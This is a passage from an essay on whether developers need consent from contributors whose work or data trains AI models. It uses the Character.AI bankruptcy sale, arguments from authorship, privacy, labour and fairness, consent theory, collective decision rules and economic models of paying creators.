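Sharing revenue by volume avoids the need to trace anything, but the sums are small. Suppose a developer set aside 100 million dollars and divided it according to the length of each text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a novel of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000. Its author would receive

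100,000,000 × 130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.87 dollars

A developer could pay more per word for novels than for web pages, or put the money into grants, as one of the writers interviewed suggested. Either choice would be a judgment about what writing deserves, which no measurement of the model could settle.

### When the company is sold

Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including its AI models and its users' chats. Its privacy policy read "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The chatbot gave similar assurances to users who asked whether their conversations were private (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). But the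 US Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the written policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of some chats.

A group of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract contained none of them.

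Character.ai's sale contract, signed on 16 November, shows how a condition can lapse. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the company's statements to the buyer about users' consent expire when the sale closes. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent", and the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, does not commit to any privacy rules after the sale. Oregon's attorney general warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

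Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the service running, that the chats have to move so users can keep using their accounts, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. This argument is reasonable for people who still use the service, but much weaker for someone who confided in a character two years ago and never came back. The company could have separated the two groups by asking them.

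Leaving out the minors' accounts also does not change the models, which are part of the sale. According to its documentation, Character.AI trains them on users' conversations, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that these included children's. Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and any models trained on it. They cited orders in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models along with the data. One order, from 2022, covered models built on children's data from Kurbo, a programme owned by WW International. Destroying a model is a blunt remedy, but compression can't reverse it. The judge may be able to tell which models are affected, because Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where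 each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

A publisher or a choir that negotiates its own licence can ask for a clause that ends the permission if the developer changes owners. Character.AI's users accepted standard terms, so their protection depends on what the judge writes into the sale order. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office has appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the judge, and the sale hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

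## Whether contributors' conditions should bind developers

Character.AI's users could not set terms for the sale of their chats, and American courts may decide that writers cannot set terms for training either. A developer might still have a moral duty to respect contributors' conditions, and legislators might have good reason to make that duty law. Surveys, experiments and juries cannot settle this by themselves, because evidence that most illustrators would agree to a use does not show that a particular illustrator agreed to it.

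### Permission and preference

Suppose a reliable survey finds that 70% of illustrators would license a drawing for non-commercial training. A developer who then trains on a drawing by one of that 70% still doesn't have her permission, because she only said what she would do if asked, and the developer hasn't asked her. The illustrators who said no have even more reason to complain.

Consent is an act towards another person. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. A preference is only a state of mind, so it does not give anyone permission. A patient can consent to an operation they dread, and an author who likes the idea of AI training can still refuse a particular company.

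A contributor's condition can bind a developer because it limits what she has permitted. If an illustrator permits only non-commercial training for two years, a developer who sells the model is in the same position as one who never asked her. But this holds only if the developer needed her permission. If she has no right to refuse training on her work, her conditions are requests, which a considerate developer may grant or decline.

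Even a right to refuse the use of their data does not entitle people to set whatever conditions they like. An author may refuse to let a developer train a model on her novel. But if she allows it on condition that the developer bar people of a certain religion from using the model, the developer should reject the condition and leave the novel out.

Survey averages can still tell a developer which licence is worth offering, and show what people expected when they shared their data.

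### Four arguments for a right against training

Contributors and their defenders have argued for such a right on four grounds.

| Ground | Premise about people | Premise about training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Whoever creates a work decides what others may do with it | Training is something developers do with the work | Developers need the author's permission |
| Privacy | Personal information should move only on terms that fit the setting in which the person shared it, unless they agree to others | Training passes it to a new recipient for a new purpose | Developers need the data subject's permission |
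| Labour | People are entitled to the value that their work creates | Developers build valuable models out of that work for nothing | Developers must pay or stop |
| Fairness | Those who profit from other people's contributions should share the gains, above all with anyone they harm | Developers profit from contributors' work and compete with them | Developers owe contributors a share |

*The Author Is Sovereign* (2025), a manifesto on copyright, holds that authorship entitles authors to "full and unconditional control" and that any use requires their explicit permission. Authors have never had that much control. Readers may learn from a novel, attack it in a review, or write another in the same genre without permission. Under unconditional control, a young painter would need permission to study a living painter's work.

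Defenders can narrow the premise so that authors control only the commercial copying of whole works, which developers do and young painters do not. That avoids the absurd result, but it does not explain what is wrong with a copy that no reader ever sees. The best answer is that the copy helps make a product that competes with the author's, but that is an argument about harm and fairness rather than authorship. Authorship alone is a good reason for conditions against reproducing or imitating a work, but a weaker reason for a veto on training.

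Training a model on someone's data can harm them even if the model discloses nothing about them. This weakens the main objection to the privacy argument, which is that a model mostly absorbs patterns and only occasionally repeats a fact about a data subject. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of an actor who records his voice for audiobooks. The same model could make him endorse a politician or deliver hate speech. The paper also describes Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites without telling anyone and built a facial recognition tool that police forces adopted. The people in those photographs had made them public, but not for that purpose. The objection does hold for data that no longer relates to anybody, and the privacy argument doesn't protect a novelist whose book contains no personal information.

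*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) raises a problem for such claims by noting that a teacher's essay on how to write philosophy shapes her students' later work, yet she owns none of that work. The comparison is imperfect, because she wrote the essay to teach with, whereas people who posted their work before generative AI could hardly have agreed, even tacitly, to a use they did not know about. However, this difference shows only that they did not consent, not that their labour gave them a claim.

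If labour does create a claim, it is a claim to value, which a developer can meet with money. An employee who has sold her labour may already have been paid what she is owed. There is no accepted way to work out what everyone else is owed. However, *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, describes a start-up, Musical AI, that raised 4.5 million dollars in January 2026 to license music according to each work's contribution to an output.

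*Dream machine* also presents the fairness argument that unlicensed training moves wealth from a large, scattered group of working creatives to a few technology companies and their shareholders. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that imitation intensifies the concern, because people can see the connection to the original workers. However, Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites estimates that users gain about ten times as much from AI as the industry earns in revenue. Contributors are users too, so they share in those gains. But the fairness argument still applies to people who lose more than they gain, such as an illustrator who loses commissions and gets a free chatbot.

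Fairness also supports paying contributors, but not giving them a veto. A levy on AI companies that funded grants for artists could be fair without anyone's consent, though it would not give an author who would refuse at any price what she wanted. Conditions about purpose, kind of user or withdrawal therefore have to be justified by authorship or privacy. The case for such conditions is strongest when the material identifies a person, such as a voice, face or medical history, and weakest for ordinary prose that a model will never repeat.

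### What valid consent requires

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine. Pistilli and Trevelin quote Hippocratic advice to conceal most things from the patient, and doctors largely decided for their patients until the 20th century. In response to Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. On the usual account, consent is valid if the person is competent to decide, agrees voluntarily and understands what she is authorising.

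#### Understanding

Pistilli and Trevelin think that consent to the use of data in generative AI cannot meet the requirement of understanding, because a model can produce endless outputs and nobody can foresee what they are agreeing to. They call this the scope problem.

The conclusion seems too strong. People often give valid consent to things whose results they cannot foresee, such as surgery or a recording contract. Bromwich and Millum (2013), writing about medical research, argue that researchers must disclose information mainly to avoid illegitimately controlling someone's decision. Consent can therefore be valid even when the person has not understood everything the researcher ought to have told her. On this view, a singer can consent to open-ended use of her voice if the developer tells her plainly that it is open-ended. The audiobook actor's consent was also valid, but it covered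 only audiobooks, so he has not permitted a political endorsement in his voice.

Developers face a harder problem when they do not know the risks themselves, though they can at least disclose this. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that even the developers of many AI systems do not fully understand how training on users' data affects privacy.

#### Voluntariness

Kyi and colleagues warn that when jobs are scarce and pay is falling, a creative worker's freedom to say no "may exist only in theory". Terms of service raise a milder form of the same problem. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that such broad agreements cannot produce real consent, although companies often have no other way to seek consent from people whose data they use.

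Whether someone accepts terms voluntarily depends more on what she would lose by refusing than on the form of the agreement. Someone who turns down one chatbot's terms can use another, so her acceptance may be voluntary even if she had no chance to negotiate. A freelancer is less free to refuse if she would lose her only client by doing so, however clear the contract is.

#### Asking millions of people

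*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why notices fail. People get so many that they stop reading. Some users are children or do not know the language. A notice also covers only the data a company is collecting at that moment, not data from years ago or people who appear in somebody else's photograph.

Even with better notices, answering requests would take contributors too much time. If 500 developers each sent a novelist one request a year and she spent ten minutes on each, she would need 83 hours a year, or about two working weeks.

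Mass consent is more workable when someone has a list of the people concerned. A publisher knows its authors. A chatbot company knows its account holders and can show them a neutral question, so it has little excuse for not asking. But it may be impossible to ask whoever wrote a blog that was abandoned in 2009.

Being unable to ask people for consent does not give a developer permission to use their data. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent because the treatment is for her benefit. A developer that trains on an unreachable blogger's posts acts mainly to benefit itself and its users, so it needs some other justification, such as a rule that the public has accepted.

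### When one person's consent affects another

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that even perfect consent from every contributor would not settle whether a use of data is legitimate. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) imagines a company that sells the police software that recognises gang tattoos. In one version, officials photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, and the police later detain Ben because he has the same one. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and Ben would not be detained.

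She then changes the source of the picture. Adam, who has left the gang and regrets joining it, willingly posts a picture of his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site. Adam has now consented and approves of the purpose, but the police still detain Ben.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Consent deals only with vertical relations, but companies make much of their money from horizontal ones, by using what they learn about some people to predict or influence similar people. Her real example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed its app, and it obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users, roughly 320 for every person who had agreed.

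People who refuse to share their data can still be affected by data from people like them. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, notes that companies can infer the preferences of people who opt out by comparing them with similar people who did not. Similarly, if 50 of the 60 illustrators who work in a certain style license their drawings, a model can learn the style, and the 10 who refused face the same competition as the rest.

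Viljoen proposes democratic control, rather than individual choice, as the test of legitimacy. She compares two bodies that record household water use in detail. Watercorp, a private company, might use the records to raise prices at peak times, promote a client's bottled drinks or sell insights to insurers. Waterorg, a public authority in a region with frequent droughts, collects them to share out water fairly. A rule based only on consent treats the two alike. A resident who withholds her records from Waterorg gains little, because it can learn about her from similar households. If many people withhold theirs, the resulting bad planning hurts the poorest and driest districts most.

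The water example is persuasive, but the tattoo example counts against relying on democratic institutions alone. The police are a public body too, and that did not help Ben. Viljoen's standard goes beyond majority rule by forbidding data uses that let one group dominate another, but somebody has to enforce it against the majority. Her account also fits water records better than memoirs, because water records are useful for showing what households have in common, whereas a memoir matters most to the woman who wrote it and the people in it.

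Ajmani and colleagues use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems without any direct contract with them. Others are affected without having contributed anything. A translator who never published a word online can lose work to a model, and patients may benefit from a diagnostic program trained on other patients' scans. These people have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't entitle them to a veto. A grocer may lose customers when a supermarket buys the land next door, but he has no right to forbid the sale. Whoever writes the general rules should hear from the translator and the patients, while decisions about a particular diary or recording should stay with the people who made it or appear in it.

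### Who decides when people disagree

Giving every contributor a veto works well until a work has several of them. Suppose each of four co-authors agrees to a licence with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

If a book has four authors and can be used only when all of them agree, about three quarters of such books will be excluded even if 70% of authors, deciding independently, would agree (1 − 0.7⁴). When one author agrees, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the other three will refuse (1 − 0.7³).

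If three votes out of four were enough, 65% of the books would be included, but 41% of all the books would be included over exactly one author's objection. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether she had agreed to accept majority decisions. Co-authors can settle this when they sign their first contract by deciding how they will vote on later uses. A majority decision then rests on everyone's consent to the procedure, as in a cooperative whose members have accepted its bylaws.

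Kyi, Gölz and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", a representative panel for cases where nobody can ask individuals. It would work like a citizens' jury drawn at random from the affected population, but it would decide on everyone's behalf whether to consent and on what conditions. One of their two scenarios concerns training generative AI.

Nobody has tried such an assembly yet. The researchers cite an experiment in which people with different privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. This is an encouraging sign that people are willing to compromise, but the participants had far less to lose than illustrators whose life's work would be licensed.

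A randomly selected assembly cannot consent on behalf of people who have not authorised it, so calling its decision "consent" overstates it. The assembly can make a fair decision about people who never took part, but that decision is closer to a jury verdict or a law than to permission. For old web pages and photographs of strangers, such a decision may be the best option available.

| Rule | Who decides | What happens to someone who disagrees | Where it fits |
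|---|---|---|---|
| Individual veto | Each contributor | Developers leave her work out | Works by one author, recognisable voices and faces |
| Majority vote | Members of a group that adopted the rule | The majority binds her unless she can leave with her work | Co-authors, choirs, collecting societies |
| Representative panel | A random sample that has heard evidence | The panel binds her unless she has a separate right to opt out | Old web data, bystanders |
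| Legislation | Elected representatives | The law binds her, but she can vote and campaign | Defaults, duties to pay, protection for non-contributors |

Unlike the other rules, legislation can bind developers who would prefer not to take part. It can also protect Ben, who has no contract with anyone. But organised interests lobby legislators, and developers can train in another country, as AI firms reminded the British government. The rules can also be combined. Parliament could set the default and the duty to pay, a panel could recommend conditions for material whose owners can't be reached, and individuals could still refuse for their own work.

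### What economic models predict

Three recent models work out what might happen if developers had to ask contributors for permission or pay them. If contributors have a right to refuse, a model can estimate the consequences of respecting that right, but it cannot show that the right does not exist.

#### Underpaid originality

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every creator owns full rights and one AI firm buys from all of them. Each creator's work is an imperfect attempt at the best answer to a user's question. More effort makes the work more accurate, but most creators also follow a common trend, so their errors are similar. The firm sets a price for each creator's effort, and each creator decides how hard to work.

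Consider a creator who ignores the trend. Each unit of her effort adds one unit to the model's value, and effort h costs her c × h² ÷ 2. To get her to work that hard, the firm has to pay c × h for every unit, or c × h² in total. So

firm's profit = h − c × h²

gain to society = h − c × h² ÷ 2

The firm's profit is highest at h = 1 ÷ (2c), and society's gain is highest at h = 1 ÷ c. The firm therefore buys half the effort that would be best for society, because buying more would raise the price it pays for every unit.

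Creators who follow the trend put in closer to the ideal amount of effort. Their work is like several reports of the same news story, where the first is very valuable and the others are nearly worthless. The socially ideal effort from each creator is therefore low, and the firm needs the first report. In a large market of similar creators, effort reaches about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call this gap between original and conventional creators the originality penalty. The penalty is relative, and an original creator can still earn more than an imitator.

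Similarity also lowers prices, because each creator who sells gives the buyer part of what the others have to sell. This is an economic version of Viljoen's horizontal relation. The researchers propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and pays each according to what she adds.

The result depends on having one dominant buyer who can measure quality. The model also treats quality as accuracy, which suits answers to maths problems better than poems. Its creators earn money only from the AI firm, so they stop working altogether when the firm can train on their work for free. Real novelists can also earn money from readers, and some write for no money. The model's intermediary has full information and serves its members faithfully, which may not be true of real collecting societies. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that individual ownership would by itself bring creators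 a good price.

#### Paid and displaced

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) derives the surprising result in its title from a model of a platform similar to Shutterstock or Adobe Stock. Customers can buy a creator's picture or generate one with an AI system that the platform has trained on creators' work. Two creators of different quality sell on the platform, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

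Suppose staying on the platform costs a creator 10 dollars a month. If she receives nothing for training, she has to earn at least that much from sales to stay. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough that customers keep buying hers. If the platform must instead share its AI revenue and she receives 12 dollars a month, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures and steer customers to the AI.

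In the model, the weaker creator loses all her sales this way, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves, the other creator eventually loses hers too. Both creators still earn more than they would without compensation. Total gains rise, but customers are worse off and the platform may earn less.

Whether this is a good outcome depends on what creators want. We can't learn this from surveys in which authors ask for payment, because those who want an income and those who want readers may give the same answer. Many of the writers interviewed about AI cared a great deal about having a human audience, which higher payment for their data would not give them.

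Compensation can remove creators' protection only if they can withdraw their data and the platform depends on it. A novelist whose book is already in a developer's dataset has no such leverage, so the theoretical model is not an argument against paying her.

#### Four rules compared

Peukert compares four copyright rules for AI training. In his model, AI is more valuable when it learns from a broad range of works and new works keep arriving. Creators produce less if nobody pays them, and existing works gradually become less useful for training. Using estimates from earlier research, he calculates the yearly gains to users, AI firms and creators, minus the costs of producing new works and running the licensing system.

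| Rule | Total gain, billions of dollars a year | Creators' net gain from royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence (all works available at a fee that an authority sets) | 98.8 | About 3 million dollars |
| Licensing market (developers need permission) | 84.6 | About 32.2 billion dollars |
| Free use without an opt-out | 79.8 | No royalties |
| Free use with an opt-out | 73.9 | No royalties |

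The opt-out comes last because refusals shrink the training data and nobody pays for new work. The statutory licence comes first because developers can use everything and the royalty is just large enough to keep new works coming. Creators receive about 2.2 billion dollars, which barely covers their extra costs. Users gain far more than anyone else, but they also bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices.

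Peukert stresses that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and he has published an online tool that lets readers change the assumptions. If administrative costs are high, for example, the best royalty can fall towards zero. The licensing market scores low partly because finding rights holders and getting their permission is expensive, so cheaper ways of asking would narrow its gap with higher-scoring options.

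His total also leaves out the loss to a photographer whose pictures a developer uses against her will. A statutory licence pays creators, which partly satisfies the fairness argument, but it is compulsory, so it does not satisfy the authorship argument at all. In this model, society gives up about 14 billion dollars a year, the gap between the top two rules, to let each creator refuse. People who think authors have a right to refuse can accept that loss, but those who care mainly about a steady supply of new work have a good reason to choose the compulsory licence.

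All three models suggest that individual rights or payments don't automatically protect creators. Two support replacing separate bargains with one body that sets or negotiates the price, but only Peukert's removes creators' choice to stay out.

### Consultation as cover

A developer can also ask people for their views without intending to act on them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

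Participation as work includes the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a dataset used by many image recognition systems, and everyone who labels pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Most do not know they are taking part. Participation as consultation means short projects such as workshops. When cities required these for building permits, some were held for show, and the experts ignored what residents told them. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which the people affected help shape the result. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies under pressure to expand can sustain it.

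*Power to the People?* (2022) recounts that American office technology companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve products and save money, and that it did not need to benefit participants. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects the three forms of participation to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks procedures by how much power they transfer to citizens. Conjoint surveys and most AI companies' forums would rank fairly low on it, because the sponsor still makes the decision.

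Calling a consultation a sham is a serious charge, but critics can make it too freely. A rejected recommendation doesn't prove the charge, since by that standard only a referendum would pass. A better test is whether some possible answer would have changed what the sponsor did. The British consultation passes, because the government openly preferred one plan and dropped it after consulting. The choir survey passes only for later uses of the recordings, since the first model was already settled.

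### What makes an input legitimate

A contributor's answer deserves to affect a developer's decision when the process meets four requirements.

Someone must have real power to refuse. When the decision concerns a single work, the author or data subject must be able to say no without losing a job or an account. Sloane and colleagues suggest alternatives for people who decline, such as a different security check for those who do not want to label pictures. When a panel is consulted, the sponsor must announce beforehand which decisions are open and accept "no training" as a possible answer.

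The people consulted should represent everyone affected, including those who dislike being asked. A developer that invites only its own users will miss authors who avoid its products and translators who lose work to them. Selecting people at random helps, as does publishing how many declined to take part.

Participants also need information that could change their minds, such as who will use the data, how much the developer expects to earn and which effects would be irreversible.

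If the sponsor departs from the result, it should publish specific reasons, such as "Separate datasets for each licence would cost 3 million dollars a year", so that critics can check the figure or offer a cheaper method. A general statement such as "We took all views into account" is not enough.

A study that fails these requirements can still be good research, but it becomes a problem when a company presents it as permission. If a legitimate panel approves a use that a contributor refuses, the developer should honor her refusal for her own work wherever it can, because the panel decided only for people who have not answered.
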